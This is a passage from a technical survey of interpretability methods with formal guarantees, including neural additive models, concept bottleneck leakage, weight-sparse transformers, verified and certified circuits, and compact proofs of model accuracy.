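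This makes the guarantees easier to obtain but limits how much they explain. The definition of a global explanation given at the start requires a simpler model to have both low error and low complexity. A merged network with a correct error bound meets the first requirement on the region that the bound covers. But removing 61.7% of the neurons from six layers of 1,000 leaves about 2,300, which is too many for a person to follow. Merging by sign can reduce each hidden layer to four neurons, which a person could follow, but it guarantees a bound on only one side, so the merged network may compute a very different function from the original.

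Proved activation patterns come closest to a readable explanation with a guarantee, at least for networks like ACAS Xu whose inputs people already understand. Each pattern is a rule that holds for every input in the region it covers. To explain the whole network, the rules would have to cover every possible input, and the number of possible patterns doubles with each neuron. Merging neurons could reduce that number, but the rules would then describe the merged network. They would hold for the original only where the error from merging is too small to change the output.

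## Networks built so that their explanation is guaranteed

The proofs about merged neurons and activation patterns concern networks that are already trained. Designers can also restrict a network before training so that some simple statement about it is true whatever weights it learns. Such statements are usually about structure, that is, which parts can affect which others, in what direction and how strongly. A guarantee about structure does not automatically provide one about the meaning of a part, such as that a unit is active exactly when a photograph shows a bird with a black wing. How much this matters depends on the design.

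### Additive models

An additive model has the form f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). In a neural additive model, each fᵢ is a small neural network with a single input. Plots of these n functions, together with b, describe the whole model. To predict an output, we read one value off each plot and add the values to b. The functions are unique, apart from constants that can move between terms, because changing xᵢ alone shows the shape of fᵢ.

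Several earlier difficulties disappear. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value no longer give different scores when they use the same baseline, because both give feature i the score fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(xᵢ′). If the score for savings rises up to 0.75 and then falls, the plot shows it. Nobody has to guess what a neuron represents, because the plots are labeled only with the names of the inputs.

The drawback of an additive model is that no feature can change the effect of another. Every additive model satisfies f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0) = 0, but this expression equals 1 for the AND network. So an additive model of AND must be wrong by at least ¼ on one of the four binary inputs, however large its parts are. Applying a threshold to the model's output fixes this for AND but not for XOR.

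A threshold also makes the plots harder to use. Suppose a bank approves an applicant if the sum is at least zero, and we want the smallest set of features that, when fixed, guarantees approval while the others vary within a given range. The applicant's sum is 2.1, and the four features can lower it by at most 1.8, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. Fixing the first feature is enough, because the others can only lower the sum by 2.0. A common greedy method starts with all features fixed and releases them one at a time if the guarantee still holds. If it starts by releasing the first feature, it can't release any other, so it returns three features instead of one.

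Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, avoid this by ranking the features first. A verifier bounds how far each fᵢ can move the sum towards the threshold, and tightens the bounds until the order is clear. The smallest sufficient set then consists of the features at the top of the ranking, and a binary search finds how many it needs. This takes a number of checks on the full model that grows with log n, after a search on each one-input network. For general networks, the standard way to find the smallest set may need 2ⁿ checks. The greedy method needs only n, but it promises only that no feature in its answer is superfluous. The average results were:

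| Dataset | New algorithm | Greedy, fixed order | Greedy, ordered by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.00 features, 36 s | 16.58 features, 635 s | 16.27 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.76 features, 133 s | 12.42 features, 474 s | 3.82 features, 408 s |
| Home-equity loans | 5.59 features, 318 s | 15.60 features, 146 s | 9.45 features, 250 s |

The new explanations were smaller throughout, though on the loan data they took longer than either greedy version. The study also tested how far one can trust the plots, which people usually draw by sampling. With 1,000 evenly spaced samples in place of each verifier call, the method took five to seven seconds, but the verifier confirmed only 31% of its explanations on the credit data and 25% on the loan data. Sampling can miss a narrow dip that reverses a decision, so the guarantee covers the functions fᵢ but not sampled plots of them.

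Some questions stay hard even when the exact functions are known. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) classifies explanation tasks by the type of component and the type of input. If each feature has a short list of possible values, a computer can find the smallest sufficient set efficiently. If the inputs are continuous and the components are neural networks, the problem is at least as hard as any in the class coNP, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it. This is consistent with the 2026 result, which counts calls to a verifier, because each call can be slow in the worst case.

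Whether a feature ever changes an additive classifier's decision is a global question. The answer depends on whether some combination of the other features brings the sum close enough to the threshold. When each feature takes only a few discrete values, this resembles finding numbers in a list that add up to a target, and Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz prove that the problem is coNP-complete. The problem is easy when the inputs are continuous and the components are smooth curves, because the sum then takes every value between its minimum and maximum.

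### Monotone and Lipschitz networks

Restricting the weights can guarantee a property without separating the features. If a ReLU network has no negative weights, raising an input can never lower the sum inside any neuron. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so the output can't fall either. The biases may have any sign, as in the AND network ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). For a credit model, this proves that more savings never lower any applicant's score, which completeness could not establish for even one applicant. The restriction doesn't determine whether more savings would raise the score or leave it unchanged.

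Monotonicity also makes sufficient sets easy to check. If the network approves an applicant, a given set can be checked with one run of the network in which every other feature takes its lowest allowed value, since that is the worst case. Finding the smallest sufficient set remains difficult, according to Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, who cite 2023 work by Harzli and colleagues. In neural additive models, the difficulty lies in checking a set rather than in finding the smallest one.

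Non-negative weights keep a ReLU network's output from falling, but they also limit the network to convex functions, whose graphs never rise above a straight line between two of their points. This is because ReLU is convex and sums with non-negative weights preserve convexity. The flat network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises to 1 and then levels off, so it is monotone but not convex. On inputs from 0 to 2, every ReLU network with non-negative weights must differ from it by at least ¼ somewhere. This can be fixed by giving some neurons the nonlinearity min(z, 0), which also never falls but bends the other way. One such neuron computes the flat network exactly, as 1 + min(x − 1, 0).

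A Lipschitz constraint limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes. With Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than L · d. ReLU never increases distances, so one valid L is the product of the layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. If a designer keeps every norm at 1 or below, L = 1 is valid. If such a network classifies by the sign of its output and outputs 0.3, no input change smaller than 0.3 can reverse the decision.

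This also lowers accuracy. If two inputs 0.1 apart belong to different classes, their outputs can differ by at most 0.1, so the classifier can't get both right with a margin above 0.05. The constraint can also be stricter than the property requires. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but each of its two layers has a norm of √2. Scaling both layers down to a norm of 1 halves the output to |x|/2.

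Neither constraint settles what any hidden neuron does, so these are guarantees about behaviour and offer little as explanations of a mechanism.

### Self-attributing networks

You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, define a self-attributing network as one that computes

f(x) = θ(x)₁ · h(x in G₁) + … + θ(x)ₘ · h(x in Gₘ)

Each G is a group of input features, h scores each group using only the features in it, and θ(x) gives each group a weight. A group's contribution is its score times its weight, and the contributions add up to the output because the network computes the output as their sum.

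The weights can depend on the whole input, however, which weakens the explanation. Suppose a network computes x₁x₂ with one group per feature. It can score feature 1 as x₁ and give it the weight x₂, while giving feature 2 a weight of zero. The contributions add up exactly to the output, but feature 2 seems irrelevant because its effect appears only in feature 1's weight.

You et al. measure such faults by insertion error. For a set S of features, they set all other features to zero and compare the change in the true function with the total contribution of the groups that lie inside S. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), let the two features contribute a and b. The true change is 0 for either feature alone and 1 for both, so the total error is |a| + |b| + |1 − a − b|, which is at least 1 for any a and b. A single group containing both features, with a contribution of 1, has zero error because it counts only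 when both features are present.

Their first theorem gives a lower bound of this kind for a sum of two products that share a third of the features. They calculated that the minimum total error grows exponentially with the number of features, and concluded that networks with one group per feature can't model even simple polynomials. That conclusion is too strong, because the total covers every possible set S, and the number of sets grows faster than the error. With 30 features, setting all contributions to zero gives a total error of 2,048, but the average over about a billion sets is only 0.000002. The theorem also concerns the contributions, not the output, which can be perfectly accurate, as the example of x₁x₂ shows. Neural additive models do lose accuracy, because their weights don't vary with the input.

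The second theorem is more useful for design. For any polynomial with m terms, at most m groups are enough to remove the error if each group matches the features in one term. Nobody knows these groups in advance for real data, so Sum-of-Parts, the method the paper is named after, learns them. One trained module generates up to 20 groups for each input, each with 20% of an image's patches. A frozen, pretrained network then classifies the image from each group alone, and a second trained module sets the weights.

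On a set of ImageNet photographs, Sum-of-Parts misclassified 26.7%, compared with 50.1% for the best earlier self-attributing network and 9.7% for the original network, which sees the whole image. On a reading-comprehension task, the error rose from 31.8% with the original network to 36.6% with Sum-of-Parts. Its feature groups also overlapped with the outlines of the labelled objects better than those of the other methods.

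You and colleagues tested whether the label can be predicted from the choice of groups alone. If it could, the module that proposes the groups would be doing the classification, and the contributions would explain little. A separate network that received only the shapes of the groups predicted the label with 0.10% accuracy, which is chance level, compared with 13.4% for groups from one competing method. This is good evidence that the groups don't reveal the label, but another test network might still find a signal. Even if there is none, the guarantee covers only the final addition, so it doesn't explain why a patch of fur led the frozen network to output "beagle".

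### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model computes a layer of concepts ĉ = g(x) and then an output f(ĉ). In the basic design, f has no other access to the input, so two photographs with identical concept values always get the same output. This guarantee follows from the architecture and holds for every input, but it doesn't show that a unit labelled "black wing" responds to black wings, or only to them.

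Training encourages each unit to predict its concept, but Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a unit can do this while also encoding other things. In the worst case, it could encode the entire input. Researchers call the surplus information leakage. A small example shows how it fits into a single number. Let the correct answer be "c₁ or c₂", and suppose unit 1 takes these values:

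| c₁ | c₂ | Correct answer | Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The unit for c₁ predicts c₁ perfectly when rounded to 0 or 1. But the answer is 1 whenever this unit is above 0.25, so the rest of the model can ignore c₂'s unit. If the four cases are equally likely, the true c₁ carries 0.31 bits of information about the answer, while the unit carries all 0.81 bits. Suppose c₁ is 0 and c₂ is 1. If an expert replaces the 0.4 in c₁'s unit with the correct value of 0, the model's answer changes from right to wrong.

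Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained models on the same task. The loss function was the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts. With λ = 1, the values of unit 1 already varied with the other concept and the answer. With λ = 0.01, their distribution resembled the answer's more than c₁'s. Leakage therefore occurred even though the two concepts fully determine the answer.

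Encoding extra information in a model's concept units improves accuracy more when the concepts alone don't determine the right answer. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. A model can improve its accuracy by encoding signs of spread in the unit for tumour grade, but a doctor who then corrects the grade changes the recommendation for no medical reason.

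*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts. If the concepts allow at most 80% and the model reaches 92%, some information has leaked. A result of zero does not rule out leakage. In the "or" example, the true concepts already allow 100% accuracy, so the model cannot exceed it even if information leaks. Measures of leaked information in bits would detect that case, but they are difficult to estimate on real data. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested theirs mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depended on the choice of classifier.

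The simplest remedy is to train the concept layer separately and round its values to 0 or 1. Parisini and colleagues say that such "hard" models have no leakage by definition. Rounding removes the extra values that the example relied on, but a binary unit may still detect water in the background instead of webbed feet if the two nearly always occur together in the training photographs. Hard models also tend to be less accurate. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), they started out much less accurate than models with a penalty on surplus information, and they improved more slowly when a person corrected only a few concepts.

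Almudévar and colleagues propose a penalty of this kind, which pulls the unit for a yes-or-no concept towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent. If every unit reached its target exactly, its value would carry no information about the input except whether the concept is present. However, training only reduces the average distance from the targets on labelled examples, so the penalty makes leakage less likely but does not guarantee that it is gone.

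Some researchers doubt that all leakage needs removing. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) cites an argument by Espinosa Zarlenga that leakage doesn't harm accuracy or corrections if the concept layer holds enough information for the task and each concept's information stays in its own part of the layer. These conditions may be enough for a doctor who wants corrections to work, but not for an auditor who takes a unit's label as a full account of what the unit contains. A side channel that carries information past the concepts removes even the structural guarantee. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such channels as a direct route for leakage.

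### Transformers with few connections

Nobody has a list of concepts long enough to build into a language model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the number of connections. The OpenAI team trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. The team then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, holding every deleted component at its average activation. At equal performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary dense models.

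One circuit determines whether a string of text should close with a single or a double quotation mark. One unit detects quotation marks, another distinguishes the two types, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its four components and the rest of the network.

Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about unfamiliar inputs supports an explanation more strongly than a good score on the task used to find it.

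A weight of zero proves that two components have no direct connection, and the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls this certainty the method's big advantage. But the claims about what the remaining components do rest on experiments rather than proof. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that averaging out the deleted components is an imperfect test of faithfulness. They also found concepts spread over several units, and report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

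A replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, found that the search for circuits can produce mechanisms that the model doesn't use. One test used a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, while the sensible version, with "she" and "he", needed about 10. In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. The search used only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, and many of the resulting circuits chose the opposite of the second person's gender. These circuits failed when both people had the same gender, whereas the full model was right on 81% of those sentences.

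The replication replaced the values of deleted components with zero instead of their average, which made the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful. It presents the results as evidence against the search method, not against sparse training.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study single weights without choosing a task. They remove a weight, see which words the model then predicts differently, and have a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. To test the rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies, which must recover at least 75% of the lost performance. Restoring it everywhere else must recover at most 25%. The rule may apply to no more than half of all positions, and it must hold on ten new samples of text.

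By this standard, 15.0% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models had a reliable description, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Sparse training therefore seems to make individual weights easier to describe, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still lack a reliable description. The reliable descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

One way to guarantee what each component of a transformer means is to compile a readable program into the transformer's weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim mention Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues presented in 2023 for this purpose. If the compiler is correct, each component does what the program assigns to it, and the result meets even the strong derivability axiom that Palumbo and colleagues left unchecked for trained networks. But somebody has to write the program first, so this works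 only for tasks that people already know how to solve step by step.

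## Circuits that provably match the network

Some circuits that researchers found in weight-sparse transformers worked on the sentences used in the search but failed on other kinds of sentence. A circuit can also fail on inputs almost identical to those used in the search. For example, suppose a circuit for the network f(x) = ReLU(x) + 10 ReLU(x − 1) keeps only the first neuron and holds the second at zero. The circuit and the network agree exactly at x = 0.5 and x = 1, because the second neuron is off at both points. At x = 1.1 the second neuron is on, so the network outputs 2.1 while the circuit outputs 1.1.

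Common search methods make such failures more likely. They start from the whole network and delete one component after another, as long as the output on the test inputs stays within a tolerance. By the end, the deletions may have used up most of that tolerance, so a slight change to an input can push the output outside it.

### Comparing a circuit with its network over a region

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan use a verifier to rule out such failures near chosen inputs. They call a circuit C input-robust if its output stays within δ of the network's at every point z of a region:

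|f_C(z) − f(z)| ≤ δ

The region consists of every image that can be made by taking one of a few chosen images and changing each pixel by at most ε. While the circuit runs, the components outside it keep fixed values, such as zero.

Verifiers normally check properties of one network, but this property involves two. Hadad and colleagues therefore combine the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that feeds both the same input. The verifier then searches the region for an input on which the two outputs differ by more than δ. In the example above, the difference is 10 ReLU(x − 1), which reaches at most 1 for x between 0.9 and 1.1. A verifier can therefore prove the circuit robust there for δ = 1 and find a counterexample for any smaller δ.

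Holding the other components at zero is questionable, since some neurons may never be at zero when the network runs normally. A second property, patching robustness, avoids this by requiring the circuit's output on an input x to stay within δ of f(x) when the components outside the circuit take the values they would have on any input z in the region. To check this, the verifier keeps x fixed and lets z range over the region. The full network runs on z and passes the outside components' values to the circuit, which runs on x. A version with three copies checks both kinds of robustness at once.

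Patching robustness guarantees little if the region is very small. If the region contained only x, the patched values would be the network's own activations on x, so every circuit would pass, including an empty one. In one run, the search returned an empty circuit, which Hadad and colleagues left out of their results.

### Four levels of minimality

The whole network always passes these tests, so a useful guarantee must also cover the circuit's size. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four levels of minimality, using a network with two binary inputs and six nodes:

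- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0

The network outputs the XOR of all six nodes, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Equal nodes cancel in pairs, so the output is x₂. In this example, a circuit is faithful if the XOR of its nodes equals x₂ on all four inputs.

| Level | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular node breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} |
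| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | {v₁} |

Removing any one node from the circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} makes it unfaithful, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is faithful by itself. In {v₂, v₄}, the two copies of x₁ cancel and leave x₂. Neither node is faithful alone, so the circuit is subset-minimal, although {v₁} is a smaller faithful circuit.

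The five-node circuit is locally minimal, because removing any of its nodes breaks it, although Hadad and colleagues present it as meeting only the weakest requirement. The circuit {v₁, v₆} does meet only the weakest requirement, because it needs v₁ but not v₆.

Five circuits are subset-minimal here: v₁ alone, and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. Proving that a circuit is subset-minimal therefore doesn't remove the multiplicity of circuits that Méloux and colleagues found.

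### What each search provably returns

The simplest search is a single greedy pass, which tries to delete each component once. If it goes through the XOR network from v₆ to v₁, it deletes only v₆, because deleting any one of the remaining nodes then breaks the circuit. It returns five nodes when one would be enough, and repeating the pass removes nothing more.

A binary search deletes half of the list at once. The circuit still works after deleting v₆, v₅ and v₄, but fails after deleting v₃ as well, so the search returns {v₁, v₂, v₃} after two checks. This circuit is smaller than the one the greedy pass finds, but only by luck. The method guarantees only that the circuit has at least one necessary node, in this case v₃.

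Greedy search has a much stronger guarantee if the test is monotone, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. A single pass then returns a subset-minimal circuit, one that contains no smaller faithful circuit. To see why, suppose the search returned a circuit C that did contain a smaller faithful circuit, and let c be a component of C that the smaller one lacks. When the search tried to delete c, the remaining components included the whole smaller circuit, so by monotonicity they would have passed the test. The search would then have deleted c, which contradicts c being in C. The XOR test isn't monotone, since {v₁} is faithful and {v₁, v₂} is not.

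| Search | Checks for n components | Guarantee for any test | Guarantee for a monotone test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | About log₂ n | Quasi-minimal | Quasi-minimal |
| One greedy pass | n | Passes through a quasi-minimal circuit | Subset-minimal |
| Repeated greedy passes | Up to about n²/2 | Locally minimal | Subset-minimal |
| Blocking sets | Can grow exponentially | None | A lower limit on size, or a smallest circuit |

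The last method relies on a duality between faithful circuits and blocking sets. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal leaves no faithful circuit. Suppose a network needs component a and at least one of b and c. Then {a} and {b, c} are blocking sets, and every faithful circuit contains at least one member of each. The smallest sets that do so, {a, b} and {a, c}, are also the smallest faithful circuits.

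This holds for every monotone test. If a set C had a member in every blocking set but were not faithful, the components outside C would form a blocking set with no member in C, which is a contradiction. In practice, the algorithm searches only for small blocking sets, then computes the smallest set of components that has a member in each. No faithful circuit can be smaller than this set, so if the set passes the test, it is a smallest faithful circuit.

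### When adding a neuron breaks a circuit

Everything in the table's last column depends on monotonicity. Hadad and colleagues prove that a test is monotone if it requires both input and patching robustness, the patching region contains the input region, and activations from different inputs can be combined freely. The last condition means that if one input in the region gives neuron A some value and another gives neuron B some value, then some single input in the region gives both neurons those values. A component added to the circuit then computes a value that patching could already have supplied, so the larger circuit can't produce new errors.

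Taken literally, this condition almost never holds in a network with several layers. One layer's activations determine the next layer's, so the two can't vary independently unless the later layer is constant throughout the region.

Hadad and colleagues give another example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x on inputs from 0 to 1. Its first two neurons always have equal values, and the third passes x on. A circuit with only the third neuron is exact under patching, because the patched values of the other two cancel. If we add the first neuron to the circuit, it computes x while the second still receives a patched value z, so the output becomes 2x − z, which can be off by up to 1. For any δ below 1, adding this neuron therefore breaks a faithful circuit, and a greedy pass would keep all three neurons.

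The condition would hold if each neuron could take any value in an interval wide enough to cover every value the previous layer could give it. But this would make the test stricter, so circuits would probably have to be larger. Hadad and colleagues don't report checking the condition on their trained networks, so their proofs of minimality for those networks are conditional on it. The robustness proofs don't depend on it.

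### Results on small image models

The experiments used four small networks and α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier. Three of the networks classify handwritten digits, everyday photographs and German traffic signs. The fourth, TaxiNet, helps steer an aircraft on the ground from images of the runway. For each circuit, the researchers chose three test images that the network handled well, from a single class where there were classes. They compared a greedy search that tested only those images with one that kept a deletion only if the verifier proved the result input-robust:

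| Network | Components | Average size, tested on images | Share of these that are robust | Average size, verified | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

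All verified circuits are robust by construction. The search without a verifier took less than half a second, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the region. Adding a few neurons or filters usually prevented these failures. The regions were small, with ε between 0.001 and 0.015. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is less than three of the usual 256 levels.

Larger regions need much larger circuits. With ε = 0.05, the verified digit circuits took 28 minutes to find and had 28.8 of the 34 neurons on average, so they hardly simplified the network.

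In these experiments, the guarantee for classifiers covers only the score of the correct class, which could differ from the network's by up to 2 for digits and photographs and 5 for traffic signs. A verified circuit might therefore score another class higher and classify the image differently from the network. In a separate test on digits, the correct class had to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up. Of the circuits tested only on images, 73% met this requirement throughout the region. They had 5.2 neurons on average, while the verified ones had 12.0.

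For patching robustness, the researchers also ran searches that held components outside the circuit at zero or at their average activation. Depending on the network, between 33% and 63% of these circuits were robust, excluding cases where the verifier timed out. On digits, the verified circuits had 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for zero patching. This is probably because a neuron with a steady activation near the chosen images matters when set to zero, but not when its patched value comes from a similar image. For photographs, the verified circuits kept 65.6 of the 72 filters and took 90 minutes each.

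Hadad and colleagues tested minimality on 50 single digit images, requiring both kinds of robustness. They looked for blocking sets of up to three neurons. A network with 34 neurons has at most 6,579 such sets. No circuit was smaller than the resulting lower limit on circuit size, and some greedy circuits matched it. If the test is monotone on this network, those circuits are as small as possible.

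### Certifying the choice of components

A verified circuit still depends on the images used to find it. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues study how much the dataset can change before the search picks different components. They use randomized smoothing, which runs an algorithm on many randomly altered copies of its input, here the whole dataset, and derives a guarantee from how consistent the results are.

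In each of 1,000 runs, the procedure deletes each example with probability p_del and applies an ordinary search method to the rest. A component's vote is the share of runs that include it. A component with a vote above a threshold τ is certified as part of the circuit, and one with a vote below 1 − τ is certified as outside it. Otherwise the procedure abstains and leaves the component out. A correction for testing many components at once keeps the overall confidence at 99.9%.

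The certificate holds for up to r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋

Suppose two datasets differ by r edits and we apply the same random deletions to both. With probability p_del^r, the deletions remove every edited example, so the search gets identical data. A component's vote can therefore differ between the datasets by at most 1 − p_del^r. A vote above τ stays above ½ if τ − (1 − p_del^r) ≥ ½, and solving for r gives the formula. With τ and p_del both at 0.9, the ratio of logarithms is 4.85, so the certificate covers four edits. Four edits can lower the vote by at most 0.344, so a vote above 0.9 stays above 0.556.

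This argument proves less than the printed theorem, in which the certified decision itself stays the same. It rules out only a change from a majority for inclusion to a majority for exclusion, or the reverse. A component with a vote of 0.556 still has a majority, but it is below the threshold of 0.9, so the method would now abstain. A single edit can have this effect. Suppose the search includes a component whenever at least one of 22 particular photographs survives the deletions. With p_del = 0.9, this happens in 1 − 0.9²² = 90.2% of runs, so the component is certified. If we remove one of those photographs from the dataset, the vote falls to 89.1% and the component drops out of the circuit.

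### More accurate than the network

Anani and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-101, an image classifier, using 50 photographs for each of 100 classes. They set p_del to 0.6 and τ to 0.95, which gives a radius of one edit. For each class, they switched off everything outside the circuit and measured accuracy on images of that class. At its best size, the certified circuit averaged 95% accuracy with 34% of the components. The best ordinary circuit reached 83% accuracy with 70% of the components, and the full network reached 78%. These tests used the same photographs as the search for circuits, but the certified circuits also did better on other image sets. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, certified circuits reached 94%, ordinary ones 60% and the full network 7%.

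That last comparison counts against faithfulness, because if the circuit is right on 94% of images and the network on 7%, they disagree on at least 87%. The test also uses only images of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would get a perfect score for crocodiles. The results show that the circuits contain what is needed to recognise a class, but not that they behave like the network.

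The components on which the method abstains may also matter to an auditor. For the class "digital watch", the certified components responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the others responded to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues call these cues spurious, but if the network uses wrists to recognise watches, an explanation of the network should include that cue.

On ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier, certified and ordinary circuits differed in peak accuracy by at most about two percentage points. On GPT-2 Small, the method searched with EAP-IG and certified connections instead of neurons. For three tasks, including naming the indirect object of a sentence, both kinds of circuit reached 100% accuracy on new prompts of the same type, but the certified ones needed 38% to 75% fewer connections.

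The certified radii for GPT-2 were as large as 59 edits to a dataset of 100 prompts. For radii of 42 or more, the deletion probability p_del was 0.99, so each run kept only one prompt on average. These large radii seem to reflect the similarity of the prompts within each task, since almost any one of them leads to the same connections. If prompts were deleted independently, 37% of runs would have no prompts left. If the search returned an empty circuit in those runs, no component's vote could exceed 63%, so the certificates depend partly on how the program handles an empty dataset.

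The method takes little compute because it can calculate each image's scores once and reuse them in all 1,000 runs. Finding a certified circuit for one class in ResNet-101 took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for an ordinary one. Larger radii need more data. With 50 images per class, radii of 11 and 59 noticeably lowered accuracy, but with 1,000 images, even the circuits with a radius of 59 did better than ordinary ones.

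### Agreement and stability

A proof that a circuit agrees with the network doesn't imply that the circuit is stable, or vice versa. The ImageNet-A results show how far a stable circuit's behaviour can be from the network's. A circuit can also agree with the network without being stable. In the network that needs a and one of b and c, a greedy search keeps whichever of b and c it tries to delete last, so the result depends on the order in which the components are listed, even though either circuit could pass verification.

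On a small network, one could select components by random deletion and then verify the resulting circuit. The circuit would still be guaranteed to match the network only near the chosen images, and the selection would be guaranteed stable only for datasets close to the original. Replacing 50 photographs of crocodiles with 50 drawings takes 50 edits, while a radius of one covers a single edit. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out that a circuit verified by Hadad and colleagues' method isn't necessarily the only correct one, and suggests that networks with circuits known by construction are a better source of right answers for testing search methods.

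### Checking a circuit against a program

Neither certificate covers what a circuit's components mean. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, gets closer to this by comparing circuits with a readable program. Somani uses a solver, a program that proves or refutes logical statements, to check four properties over a fixed list of prompts:

- The circuit and the program choose the same answer on every prompt.
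- Changes that are irrelevant to the task don't affect the choice.
- Every connection is needed for at least one prompt, which is local minimality applied to connections.
- Small changes to the circuit's last internal state don't affect the choice.

The last property covers a continuous range, but when the answers' scores are linear in that state, it is easy to check. Changing each number in the state by at most ε can reduce one answer's lead over another by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. If the lead is 0.3 and the sum is 20, changing each number by less than 0.015 cannot reverse the order of the two answers.

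In a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, circuits with three and six connections had all four properties on tasks about closing quotation marks and brackets. Each task had only 128 possible inputs, so running them all would have proved that the circuit and the program agree. The solver was more useful for the continuous range.

To handle a model the size of GPT-2 Small, Somani had to change the network. He replaced its attention function and its nonlinearity with piecewise linear ones, removed the steps that normalise activations, and installed short programs in place of the attention heads in the circuit. He then adjusted only the programs' output weights. The resulting circuit for quotation marks has three connections, and the solver proved all four properties on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. The proof covers only those prompts, on the modified model in exact arithmetic. Circuits that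 Somani extracted without installing programs were often nearly right but made mistakes on new prompts. For brackets, the only exact circuit kept all 144 attention heads.

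## Proving a model's accuracy from an understanding of its mechanism

Somani's solver compared circuits with a readable program on a fixed list of prompts. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pursue a more ambitious goal in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use interpretations of a network to prove how often the whole network is right on all its possible inputs, without running them all. They also treat the proof as a test of the interpretation, because people who understand why a network works should be able to write such a proof.

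### A checking program that never overstates

Each proof has two parts. One is a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a pen-and-paper argument that, for any weights, this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a trained network therefore proves a lower bound on that network's accuracy. The record of the program's run makes up nearly all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the amount of computation. They measure its quality by tightness, the proved bound divided by the true accuracy.

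For any network, one such program returns 0 without reading the weights, and another runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy. A program could also run the network on half the inputs and count the rest as wrong, so the lower bound it proves can't exceed 50%. In a podcast interview with Filan (2025, *40*), Gross described this trade-off as the baseline for a proof that uses no understanding of the network. A compact proof has to give a higher bound for the same computation, which doesn't include the time people spend studying the network or searching for the proof.

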